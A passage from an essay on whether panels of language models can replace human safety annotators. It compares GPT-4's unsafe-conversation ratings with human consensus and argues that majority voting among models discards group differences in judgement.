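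In *Annotation alignment*, Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024) compared five models' ratings with the share of people who found each conversation unsafe. GPT-4's safe-or-unsafe ratings correlated with that share at 0.59, compared with 0.51 for the median person. But the average of three randomly chosen people reached 0.72, so a model that can replace one annotator may still be a poor replacement for a small group. A panel of models should therefore have to match a group of people rather than a single annotator.

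When Movva and colleagues split the human raters into two random halves, the halves' average ratings had a correlation of 0.95, so noise in the human ratings did not cause GPT-4's departures from the consensus. Many of these departures followed a pattern. GPT-4 rated 27 conversations safe that most people found unsafe, and in 17 of these the user had asked for medical, legal, financial or personal advice and received a bland answer. It rated 21 conversations unsafe that most people accepted, and in 15 of these the chatbot had made a biased remark, such as a positive stereotype, or had failed to object to a hateful one.

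These disagreements look more like differences over rules than misreadings. The raters' stricter view of advice resembles Claude Haiku's labelling in Vishnubhotla and colleagues' study, where five other models would usually have outvoted it. A majority vote among models can decide a policy question in a way that most people would reject.

### One written policy or a range of judgements

One response is to hold the panel to a single written policy. A crisis service must decide whether to contact someone, and it needs rules it can explain and apply the same way to everyone. On this view, the gold label is the one the policy implies, and an annotator who departs from it has made a mistake. The clinicians who labelled the CRADLE posts worked this way, revising their guidelines after each disagreement. If a panel's labels differ from the policy, the team can often correct them by changing the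 instructions.

The opposing view is that some disagreement is informative, and a single label discards it. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, note that rating criteria often allow several valid readings of an item. Yang, Gallé and Goldfarb-Tarrant, in *There are no solutions, only trade-offs*, found that the usual ways of combining safety ratings erase differences between groups of annotators. A majority label may then reflect what the largest group finds harmful.

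Omar and colleagues tested this on DICES. Four models passed when the human labels came from all the raters. Only Gemma-3-12B also passed separately in each of 13 groups defined by age, education, gender or race. The other three failed among Latinx raters, which Omar and colleagues interpret as misalignment with that group. But a model can also fail their test because there are too few data to show that it is good enough, and Movva and colleagues found that DICES was too small to tell whether GPT-4 matched some groups better than others. Raters' agreement with GPT-4 often varied as much within a group as across the whole pool.

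A panel of models is badly suited to representing a range of human views, because voting removes variation by design. A single model may not capture that range either. When Movva and colleagues asked GPT-4 which of two racial groups had found a conversation more unsafe, its answers were almost unrelated to the real differences. A team that wants to preserve the range of human judgements has to collect those judgements from people.

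How to check a label depends on what it describes. A written definition can largely settle whether a post mentions a plan for suicide, and people who miss the plan are wrong. Whether a joke is degrading depends more on who is reading it. A platform still needs a rule for deciding whether to remove the joke, but the rule can take the range of views into account, for example by removing posts that at least a fifth of raters in any group find unsafe. A majority vote of models cannot apply such a rule without human ratings to show when a post reaches that threshold.
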